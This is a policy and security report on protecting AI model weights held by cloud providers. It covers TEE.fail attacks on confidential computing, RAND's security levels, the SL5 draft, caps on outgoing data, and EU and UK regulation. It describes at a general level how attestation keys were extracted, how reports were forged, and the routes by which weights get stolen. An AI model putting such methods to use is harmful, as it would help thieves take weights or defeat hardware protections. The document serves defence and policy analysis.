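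### Attacks by someone with access to the server

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on protected areas. The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system, and places a device between the processor and the memory to observe the encrypted traffic. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) noted that two other such attacks had come out weeks before.

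The researchers recovered secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that Intel's system rated as trustworthy. With such a key, they could sign a false report for a computer that had no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

The attackers passed Nvidia's check while running the work unprotected, without breaking into an Nvidia accelerator. They presented a genuine Nvidia report from one computer as though it belonged to another. A developer's key service could accept such a report and send the key to the weights to a thief.

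AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that the company planned no fix, because its technology isn't meant to stop physical attacks. Intel didn't plan one either, according to SC Media. This is consistent with what both companies had told buyers, since they designed these products for data centres whose operator provides the physical security. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator.

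The gap is serious when the provider owns the building, because the attack requires both control of the operating system and physical access to the server. A hacker in another country may take over the operating system but can't open the server, while a technician may be able to open it but lack the passwords. The provider has both kinds of access, and a government that can give it orders might too. Confidential computing is therefore strong protection against remote intruders and ordinary administrators, including the kind of escape between tenants that threatened AI clouds in 2025. It mostly makes spying by a determined provider slower, riskier and more likely to leave evidence.

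Spreading requests at random helps to protect prompts. Suppose that a provider has 10,000 protected servers and a dishonest employee tampers with one. A user who sends 1,000 requests has this chance of reaching it at least once:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

The employee would see about one in every 10,000 requests and couldn't choose which users they came from. The same precaution doesn't protect the model's weights if each server holds a complete copy, because an attacker could then steal them from a single compromised server.

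Later defences work around the flaw without removing it. The flaw is that the processors always encrypt the same data at the same place in memory in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeats. Intel has indicated that no software update can change this on existing chips, and Chuang and colleagues expect the problem to last for the foreseeable future. Some services now check that a server is in a known cloud data centre, or accept reports only from a list of individual processors in secure places. Both measures stop a stranger who copies a key and forges reports at home, but they do less against the cloud company, whose servers are on the list.

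Apple goes further. It keeps inventories of its hardware that others can verify and relies on roots of trust from several makers, according to Carroll of the trade publication Converge Digest. An attacker who had only Intel's key would presumably fail the other checks. Google uses custom motherboards meant to resist physical attack, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*. These should make an attack by an outsider harder, but Google designs the boards and so may be able to get around their protections.

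### What the protection doesn't cover

Encrypted traffic still reveals its size, timing and destination. A cloud company that can't read a hospital's notes may see that the hospital sent forty long requests at 3 a.m., which could reveal an emergency. Inside the server, the timing of data transfers to an H100 could also leak information, according to elsiejang1. Relays that hide the sender help, but they can leak too. NCC Group found a timing-based weakness in Google's relay, according to a summary by Particle News. Padding all messages to the same length and sending them at fixed intervals would hide more, but it would slow answers and waste capacity.

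Faulty software inside the protected area has done more demonstrable harm than physical attacks. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two incidents in November 2026 at small companies that sell private AI services. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited flaws in the software that served the model and ran malicious code inside the protected area for part of the period from 6 to 8 November. NEAR AI's hardware worked as designed, which meant it also shielded the attacker's code.

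Both companies had published code that anyone could inspect. Volunteers who reviewed NEAR AI's software warned in August that some of its administrative controls needed no password, but they missed the flaws that completed the attack. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, also missed a flaw that could have let Venice, a reseller of such services, read answers it was supposed to pass on unread. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software, which took place in 2025 and covered a component that these companies share. Publishing the code doesn't ensure that anyone competent has checked it, and a hospital can't check it itself.

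Confidential computing also doesn't keep a service running. The cloud company still controls the electricity, the network and the control plane, so it can switch off a server it can't read. The key service adds another point of failure, because if it goes down, servers already running can continue but new ones can't load the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs it, at least for the riskiest models. This would protect the weights better but could slow recovery from an outage.

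Everyone in the arrangement still has to trust the chipmaker. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's processors did not securely check the signatures on microcode, the chip's lowest-level instructions. Someone could have loaded malicious microcode beneath the protection, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. AMD has since issued a fix. A dishonest or coerced chipmaker would be harder to detect, because its own signature is the evidence that the chip is genuine.

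Most tenants are probably better off moving some of their trust from a cloud company to Intel, AMD or Nvidia, since the chipmaker doesn't run the servers and has no everyday access to them. But even fewer companies make suitable chips than run large clouds. If someone stole a chipmaker's master signing key, attestation would lose its value on that company's chips in every cloud at once. This common-cause failure would be larger than the one caused by the key stolen from Microsoft in 2023, which worked only on Microsoft's services.

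Attestation depends on digital signatures, so a mathematical breakthrough against the signing algorithms could let an attacker forge reports without opening a server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this among the risks that every such system inherits. They also warn that a thief could copy encrypted weights now and decrypt them if someone later finds a way. NIST, the American standards agency, has issued newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Moving attestation to those standards could take longer than updating a website, because the signing key is in the chip when it leaves the factory, and some chips already in data centres may never be able to produce the new signatures.

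## Security levels for protecting model weights

Confidential computing protects a model's weights mainly while the model is running. A thief can still get them by bribing an engineer, copying a forgotten backup or stealing a disk. A developer therefore has to decide which thieves it wants to stop, and then close every route they could use. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and then gave developers a common scale for this decision in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

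### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

RAND defines each level by the attacker that a system should probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Some of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Access controls, multifactor sign-in, a reputable cloud |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted storage, guarded data centres, tests by outsiders |
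| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few copies of the weights, on machines that no other organisation uses |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, a hardware limit on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection |

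SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by the same states, but the attacks differ in how much effort those states put in. The leading states can run more than 100 operations a year at the SL4 level of effort, but only a handful at the SL5 level.

The higher levels also require more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer has to hold even if all the others fail. If testers break one, RAND counts the whole system as having failed.

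RAND offered these measures as a rough guide, not as a certification standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore much harder to interpret than one about SL2.

Renting computers helps a company meet the lowest security level but becomes a problem at higher ones. A small company meets much of SL1 by using a modern cloud. At SL3, RAND allows no outside service to have access to the weights, which is hard to reconcile with a hosted service such as Amazon's Bedrock, where AWS runs its own copy of the model. SL4 requires at least a separate room for the developer's machines. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service couldn't meet the SL4 storage rules, though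 a more "boutique" one might.

### The routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Four groups are familiar forms of hacking: running malicious code, stealing passwords or keys, breaking the system that checks them (as in the 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key), and getting around that system, for example through a less protected copy of the weights.

A fifth group, specific to AI, includes exploiting flaws in machine learning software and "distillation", in which the thief trains a new model on the original's answers. The remaining groups are eavesdropping (including on the radio signals that computers give off), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or blackmail of staff. Physical entry ranges from planting a device to a military takeover of the building.

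RAND found real cases of most of the 38 attack routes it listed. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Eight of the routes were probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states, so a company that has only defended itself against criminals may have no protection against those eight. RAND also thought its estimates might be too low, because states often keep their best methods secret for years.

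Spending more to block one route of theft doesn't make up for neglecting another. A developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a technician who carries them out on a disk, and in a rented data centre that technician works for another company.

### The SL5 standard

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), contains 43 controls in 10 families. Nearly all of them add to controls in SP 800-53, a widely used NIST catalogue. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

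The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND's levels deal only with the theft of weights, while the draft also covers protecting research secrets and preventing sabotage.

The task force wants a developer to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. This explains why the draft starts with buildings, hardware and staff. A company can change a software setting in an afternoon, but it can't put up a shielded building or design a chip in six months. Four decisions have to come years earlier:

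- **The building.** Rooms for the weights follow American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, usually no windows, and shielding against radio leakage.
- **The chips.** An accelerator should be able to block the server around it from reading its memory. The maker has to include this before it sends the finished design to the factory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for part of it.
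- **The layout.** Systems that touch the weights sit in a "Weight Enclave", which must fit in one building. Two enclaves can't have a direct network link, and large transfers between them go by encrypted disk, which could rule out training one model across several sites.
- **The staff.** Employees fall into five tiers, with deeper background checks for those closer to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

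The draft addresses "the organization" and doesn't divide the work between a tenant and its landlord. Judging by who controls what, the division in a rented data centre would probably look like this:

| Control | Requirement | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing exfiltration | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave | The developer sets the rate and checks the device, and the provider installs it |
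| Hardware separation | The accelerator decides which of its memory the server can read | The chipmaker designs it, and whoever buys the chips must demand it |
| Unescorted access | At least two people from the top tier are present, and everyone else has an escort | The provider controls the doors, and the developer decides who qualifies |
| Dual authorisation | Two people approve any sensitive operation on the weights or their keys | The developer |

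The second control is awkward for a tenant because the provider usually buys the chips. The developer would have to put the requirement in its rental contract and rely on the provider to get it from Nvidia. The third would change how the provider works. A technician replacing a broken server would need to pass the developer's vetting or be escorted throughout, which is hard to imagine in a hall shared with other tenants.

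Certification is also weak. The developer's own security chief, or a site security manager, would approve the building, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. In a rented building, the tenant's security chief would be certifying walls and alarms that belong to another company.

### A data centre that only runs finished models

The draft's SL5 network is for training, research and internal use. It has no outside connection, so it can't serve a public chatbot. In *Security*, a talk given a year before the draft, Thiergart (2025) asked whether developers could run models for customers at SL5.

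RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) gives a partial answer. It proposes a building designed only to run trained models and relies on three techniques.

The first is partitioning, in which engineers split the system into separate parts with as few connections as possible, so that an intruder who controls one part doesn't automatically reach the next. For example, the part that receives questions doesn't need to hold the weights.

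The second is the data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. One common kind is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A data centre that answers questions needs at least one path in and another out. An intruder who gets malicious code in through the inward path can't receive replies over it. But the outward path still carries data, so a diode alone wouldn't stop a compromised server from hiding pieces of the weights in its answers.

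The third is formal verification of the protocols, the rules by which the parts exchange messages. It proves mathematically that a design follows its rules for every possible input, while ordinary testing tries only some inputs. One rule might be that a message leaving the part that holds the model can contain only text, up to a fixed length. The proof doesn't help if the rule is badly chosen. Proofs also become harder as designs grow, which is one reason to leave out every unnecessary feature.

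RAND believes such a data centre could be built today with proven technology. This seems to contradict its view two years earlier, but the new design is much narrower in scope. It doesn't cover training, its software is fixed, and few people or networks can connect to it. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the evidence for feasibility comes from the individual parts and not yet from a working building. The developer must separately protect the site where it trains the model, because a thief could steal the same weights there.

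Security at this level can also make outages longer. One SL5 rule that RAND gives as an example would forbid engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. Microsoft's engineers needed a newly written update to end their November outage, and an isolated data centre would have to review such an update before allowing it onto the network.

### How long a limit on outgoing data delays a thief

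Weights are large and most legitimate outputs are small, so a developer can slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves. For a one-terabyte set of weights and a limit of one megabit per second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

A thief may not need all of a terabyte-sized file of weights. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is cut to four bits, which would halve a file that stores each weight in one byte. Many models also consist of separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file.

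| Limit | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (an ordinary fast link) | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's ceiling at SL5) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the full file a year (RAND's example at SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's example for one server at SL3) | 285 years | 29 years |

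The SL4 limit on network connections still applies at SL5. The SL5 limit looks looser because it counts everything that leaves the isolated network, including disks and paper that several people have approved.

None of these limits makes theft impossible, but a long delay gives the developer time to notice, and a thief who succeeds after years gets an old model. The group that stole Microsoft's key had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. In six weeks, a thief could copy 45% of the terabyte at one megabit per second, but less than 0.6% at the SL4 rate. However, IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that Chinese state hackers have stayed hidden in critical American networks for months or even years.

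A limit on how much data can leave a data centre protects the weights less when the developer keeps copies in several places. If 20 data centres hold the weights and each may send out data equal to 5% of the file a year, a thief with access to all of them could take a different part from each and have the whole file in a year. The limit therefore has to apply to the total sent out from all the copies.

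The main difficulty with capping outgoing data is that a popular chatbot has to send so much of it. A 300-word answer takes up about 1,800 bytes, so an allowance of 50 gigabytes a year covers about 76,000 answers a day. A service that sends a million answers an hour needs enough capacity to send a terabyte in 23 days. Compressing the text would help, but not enough. For public services at SL5, RAND instead suggests a sealed device that holds the weights and physically can't output them. Nobody had built one for large models when RAND made the suggestion.

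This probably explains why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different systems. A strict limit suits a research cluster whose staff need only short results. The task force's draft lets each developer choose the rate.

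A limit also does nothing to prevent the theft of a disk, and does little to protect small secrets. The idea behind a better training method, for example, may fit in a few lines of code. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues propose a separate security scale for such secrets. Its top two levels could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

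### What developers say they do now

Most of the public evidence comes from developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks and finds that protection of weights is a common component. Amazon, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Nvidia are among the twelve developers, but their frameworks concern the models they develop themselves, so a tenant can't treat them as promises about its own weights.

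Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own label and isn't the same as RAND's SL3. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and company computers run only approved software. Anthropic has also begun to limit how fast data can leave the places where the weights are stored, but it called these limits preliminary and didn't state the rate.

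Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, recommends that all AI developers have security roughly at SL4 once their models can replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic itself promises only to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to pursue ambitious security research, and it won't commit to SL4 unilaterally.

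GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic used to promise to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since otherwise the most careful developer falls behind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that a company should at least try hard to do what it thinks everyone should have to do.

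Anthropic's argument is stronger when applied to public safety than to protecting its own property. Someone who wants a dangerous model can steal whichever is least protected, so one developer reaching SL4 doesn't make the world much safer if a rival with a similar model stays at SL2. But SL4 would still protect Anthropic's own weights, and Anthropic doesn't need anyone else's agreement to pay for it.

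The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers, which applies to every tenant. It argues that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage, and that this should include espionage by the companies that host its weights. Such a theft is unlikely, because a provider caught stealing from a tenant would probably lose far more than it gained. The essay doesn't show that one has happened, but it does show that a developer's own list of controls proves little about the security of a copy on another company's premises.

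Outside estimates of developers' security levels are scarce. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well below the rest. That personal estimate is now a year and a half old. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report from the same spring that was similarly bleak about new American data centres.

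### Where ordinary standards fall short

A provider can hold every common security certificate and still leave weights exposed. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that trains large models, and found six gaps:

- **Internal traffic.** Most standards concentrate on data entering and leaving. In training, most data moves between accelerators, too fast for ordinary inspection.
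- **Management systems.** An intruder who controls the software that runs the machines can spread across the whole cluster.
- **Hardware and firmware.** A few suppliers make the key parts, so buyers have little power to demand better security.
- **Checkpoints.** These are copies of the model that a developer saves during training so that it can resume after a fault. Each one is also a portable copy of the weights.
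- **Detection and response.** Monitoring may not keep up with the traffic, and stopping a suspicious training run wastes expensive computing time.
- **Physical security.** Outside classified sites, standards rarely deal with signals that leak from equipment.

The checkpoint gap is the easiest to overlook, because cloud providers rightly tell customers to save checkpoints often. Following this advice creates many more files to protect. The foundation recommends treating the systems that store them as highly privileged.

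The study covers only data centres with one owner and one tenant. Renting also raises the question of who fills each gap, since the provider may run the management systems while the developer creates the checkpoints. NIST has started on the same problem with *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft that compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and makes basic recommendations. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* gave 25 September as the deadline for comments on the draft.

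### Cost, slower research and missing evidence

The cost objection is stronger for small developers. RAND suggests a security team of about 100 people for SL4. At $500,000 per person, the team would cost $50 million a year, or about an eighth of 1% of Anthropic's annualized spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up with 50 employees would need a security team twice the size of its existing staff. Shielded buildings and custom hardware would add much more to the cost, but neither RAND nor the task force has published a total.

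The large developers may lose more from slower research than they spend on the buildings. In a Weight Enclave, engineers can't write and run code interactively, because every program must first pass tests and receive a digital signature. Thiergart also warned that dividing information as strictly as governments do would reduce productivity too much, that government clearances take too long, and that engineers won't move to a data centre in the desert. To limit the slowdown, the 2026 draft would let staff and AI systems experiment more freely outside the enclave, on the wider isolated network. Only a trial could show whether this is fast enough for a company racing its competitors.

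Security claims are also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) leaves some details out of the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is a fair reason, but without those details outsiders can't tell a weak system from a strong one. An independent reviewer who sees the full details and publishes only a conclusion would solve much of the problem. Anthropic's policy already provides for outside review of some of its risk reports. For a rented data centre, the reviewer would also need access to the provider's systems, which the developer may have no right to grant.

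IAPS argues that private firms will underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, which also affects national security and other companies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the missing technology. Public money would be easier to justify for shared tools, such as a sealed device for weights, than for one company's own defences.

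### Would strict security favour the largest providers?

If governments or customers demanded SL4 or SL5, many providers would probably drop out. A small provider can't easily persuade Nvidia to change a chip, and neoclouds already have trouble hiring security specialists. Developers would have fewer qualified providers to choose from, and more weights would be stored in the same few companies' buildings. A flaw shared by all of one provider's sites would then expose more models at once.

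The rules could be narrower than this suggests. Anthropic recommends SL4 only above certain levels of capability, and wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. A provider that hosts only ordinary business software wouldn't need SL4.

Strict security seems more likely to favour companies that can afford a dedicated building than those with the largest clouds. The hyperscalers have the money and staff, and they design some of their own chips, but their ordinary business depends on sharing buildings, networks and management software among many customers, which the higher security levels forbid. A neocloud that builds one data centre for one developer has less to separate, and so does a developer that leases its own building, as Anthropic plans to do.

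## What the law requires of providers in the EU, Britain and the United States

RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft are voluntary. Cloud companies also have legal duties, which are heaviest in the EU, but lawmakers wrote most of these laws to keep banks running or to protect personal data, and hardly any of them mention model weights. A provider's duties depend largely on whether a law applies to the company that owns the model or the company that owns the data center.

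The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes furthest in putting cloud companies under direct supervision. It has applied since January 2025 and covers banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*.

### How the EU chooses critical providers

Every financial company under DORA must keep a register of its technology contracts. Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use the registers to find suppliers that the financial system can't easily do without. DORA calls these critical third-party providers, and financial regulators oversee them directly.

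The law sets four criteria for the authorities to consider: how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its financial customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the first round of designations. The authorities collected the registers, assessed the candidates together with national supervisors, and let each candidate object before they decided. Unlike market shares, the registers show how many banks would be in trouble if one provider failed.

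On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities named 19 companies as critical ICT third-party providers. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the list also includes data centre and network companies and suppliers of specialist financial technology. No neoclouds are on the list.

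The EU has not designated any specialist AI developers under DORA either, but that will probably change. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that such developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps run the oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining. DORA lets a supplier apply for designation, and the authorities then have six months to decide. There is no timetable for designating any AI developer.

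A bank's dependence on an AI developer is harder to measure than its dependence on a cloud provider. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock has its contract with AWS, so supervisors must look further down the supply chain to find Anthropic.

### What the overseers can make a provider do

Each critical provider gets a lead overseer from one of the three authorities. The overseer can demand contracts, audit reports and incident reports, and can inspect premises. DORA requires it to assess the provider's security and availability, the physical protection of its data centres, its recovery plans, its testing, and how easily customers can move their data and software elsewhere.

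The overseer can then make recommendations about how the provider installs patches or encrypts data, or about contract terms that would create a single point of failure. It can also recommend that the provider not hand critical work to a subcontractor outside the EU, if it finds a clear and serious risk.

A provider that withholds information, blocks an inspection or fails to report on its follow-up faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a provider with a turnover of €100 billion a year, the most it could pay is:

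€100 billion ÷ 365 × 1% × 183 days ≈ €500 million

That is 0.5% of a year's turnover, a twentieth of the highest fine for a first breach of the Digital Markets Act. The penalty is based on the designated provider's turnover, so the amount could depend on whether that means the European subsidiary or the whole group.

A provider faces no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. It has 60 days to accept it or explain why not, and the overseer can make an inadequate explanation public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. This is a much bigger threat than the fine, but it is hard to use on a provider that banks can't replace, so it is most believable against the least critical of the 19 providers. Ordering every bank off AWS within a month, for example, could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

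Clancy and Pielichata (2026) raised another doubt in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*: regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. DORA's text supports this. The overseer can inspect a site outside the EU only if the provider agrees and the local authorities don't object. Otherwise it must work from the documents it has. Amazon's October 2025 outage, for example, began in Virginia but stopped some customers' data warehouse queries in every region. An EU overseer worried about that dependency would need Amazon's consent to inspect it on site.

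A provider from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, or financial companies must stop using its services. The subsidiary gives the authorities a company under the jurisdiction of European courts. Springlex's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022) reproduces the lawmakers' explanation that penalties on foreign providers would be hard to collect without one.

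DORA also regulates providers through their customers. A bank's contract for a critical function must give the bank and its supervisors the right to inspect and audit the provider. These rights matter because a customer on AWS's standard terms would be unlikely to get them by asking. The bank must also have a plan for leaving the provider, and it stays responsible for its own technology risks even when the authorities oversee the provider.

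### What the oversight has produced so far

The authorities spent most of the first year preparing. They appointed the banking authority as lead overseer for all 19 companies, drafted plans for 2026 and set up joint examination teams, according to PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026). The providers pay for the oversight through fees that began in 2026. DORA requires overseers to publish almost every penalty, but neither PwC Legal nor Business Quarter mentions one.

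The clearest result so far is information about failures. Financial companies reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and nearly a third of them (about 1,100) started with a failure at a supplier, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* adds that only 10% had to do with cybersecurity and that the direct effect on clients was generally limited. The figures are consistent with the outages of 2025 and 2026, which the providers' own software caused. They don't show how many of the 1,100 came from the same few suppliers, which one would need to know to judge concentration.

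*European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers to AI-assisted attacks and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. The overseers can already make recommendations about patching, but they may soon face a harder test of whether providers follow them.

The bank is responsible for meeting the reporting deadlines. It must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after noticing it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours and a final one within a month. The bank often depends on its provider for the facts. In the Gulf, AWS took nearly 36 hours to attribute the damage to drones. A European bank in that position would have had to file its first notice while AWS was still describing a power problem.

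### NIS2 and the company's managers

DORA covers cloud companies only because banks use them, but the EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers medium-sized and large cloud and data centre companies, including neoclouds, whoever their customers are. These companies must manage their risks with measures that include backups, access controls, encryption, checks on suppliers and plans for handling incidents.

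NIS2 also requires senior managers to approve the security measures, oversee them and take training, and national law must allow the authorities to hold them liable for failures. In serious cases a chief executive can temporarily lose the right to run the company. These rules seem aimed at decisions such as Microsoft's in 2021 to stop replacing its consumer signing keys, where the danger was known in principle and no senior manager had to approve the decision.

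After a significant incident, the provider must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. An EU regulation from 2024 defines "significant" for cloud companies. A complete outage counts after 30 minutes. A partial outage counts if it lasts over an hour and affects more than 5% of the service's EU users, or more than a million of them. An incident also counts if attackers compromise customers' data.

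Under that last rule, NIS2 covers a tenant's model weights because they are data on the provider's machines. A suspected theft would trigger the 24-hour warning, but that warning goes to the authority. The provider must tell customers only where appropriate, and then "without undue delay", with no fixed number of hours. The regulation separately makes the theft of trade secrets reportable, but only if the secrets are the provider's own. A developer that wants to know within a day that someone has copied its weights should include that requirement in its contract.

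Enforcement of NIS2 depends on national governments. It is a directive, so each EU country had to pass its own law by October 2024. A cloud company answers mainly to the country where it has its main EU establishment. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 countries that they hadn't finished putting the directive into national law. They included Ireland and Luxembourg, where the three largest cloud companies have their main European subsidiaries.

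Customers with their own duties under NIS2 or DORA must also check their suppliers. Liber (2026), in *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain*, points out that customers of cloud software can often see little of their provider's security controls or of what the provider depends on. A hospital could ask AWS which services rely on a database in Virginia, but it can't be sure the answer is right.

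One failure can trigger reports under several laws, so the Commission proposed in November 2025 to let companies file them through a single portal. Osborne Clarke's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 on digital operational resilience for the financial sector* (2025) marks the proposed changes to DORA. A single portal would reduce paperwork during an emergency, but it would also add another shared system that companies all need at the same time.

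### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a version of which Britain kept after leaving the EU, divides companies into controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle it on their behalf. A cloud company is usually a processor. It may use the data only as its customer instructs, must secure it appropriately, and must delete or return it when the service ends.

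A processor also needs its customer's permission before it passes data to another company. This rule leads to disclosures like OpenAI's list of the companies that handle its business customers' data, which includes its six cloud suppliers.

If someone steals personal data, the processor must tell the customer without undue delay. The customer then has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and must warn the people affected if the risk to them is high. Regulators can fine a processor that breaks these rules up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People harmed by the breach can also sue the processor, a right that none of the other laws here gives as clearly.

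Regulators fine data processors for security failures. In March 2025, Britain's Information Commissioner fined Advanced Computer Software Group, which ran software for the health service, £3.07 million after hackers got in through a customer account without multifactor sign-in. The regulator held the company responsible, though a provider might have blamed the customer, citing a "shared responsibility" page.

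A model's weights aren't obviously personal data. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that its anonymity depends on how easily someone could extract people's details from it. So GDPR might cover the weights of a chatbot that can reproduce private letters from its training data but not the weights of a weather model, even though the latter could be worth just as much to a thief.

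### The AI Act binds the developer

The EU's AI Act is the only European law that requires protection for the model itself. This requirement applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs in this category. The company responsible must provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". The Act's preamble mentions securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

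In the act, "provider" means whoever develops the model and puts it on the market, not the company that supplies the computing. When Claude runs in an Amazon data centre, Anthropic has the duty to protect Claude and the machines it runs on. Amazon has the same duty only for models it develops itself. If a technician carried Claude's weights out of Amazon's building on a disk, the Commission could act against Anthropic, and Anthropic would have to rely on its contract with Amazon.

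This can still work if the developer is a big enough customer to insist on guards, inspections and separate rooms, as Anthropic and OpenAI probably are. A smaller developer with a powerful model would have the same legal duty but much less bargaining power. Developers also can't rely on a provider's security certificates alone, because ordinary security standards leave several gaps for AI.

Developers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious security breach such as stolen weights. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law doesn't define "adequate", so the first disputes will probably be about whether a developer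 followed the code.

The Commission has also been preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act. Its main aims have been to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to set common rules for how governments buy cloud services. It isn't in force and adds no security duty yet. If it becomes law, providers that want government customers would have to meet its purchasing rules.

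### Britain's two regimes

On paper, Britain has had oversight like DORA's since January 2025. The Treasury can designate suppliers as critical third parties to the financial sector, and the Bank of England and the two financial regulators can then set rules for them and investigate them. Designated suppliers must report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected financial companies. The regulators can't fine a supplier, but they can criticise it publicly or stop it from serving financial companies.

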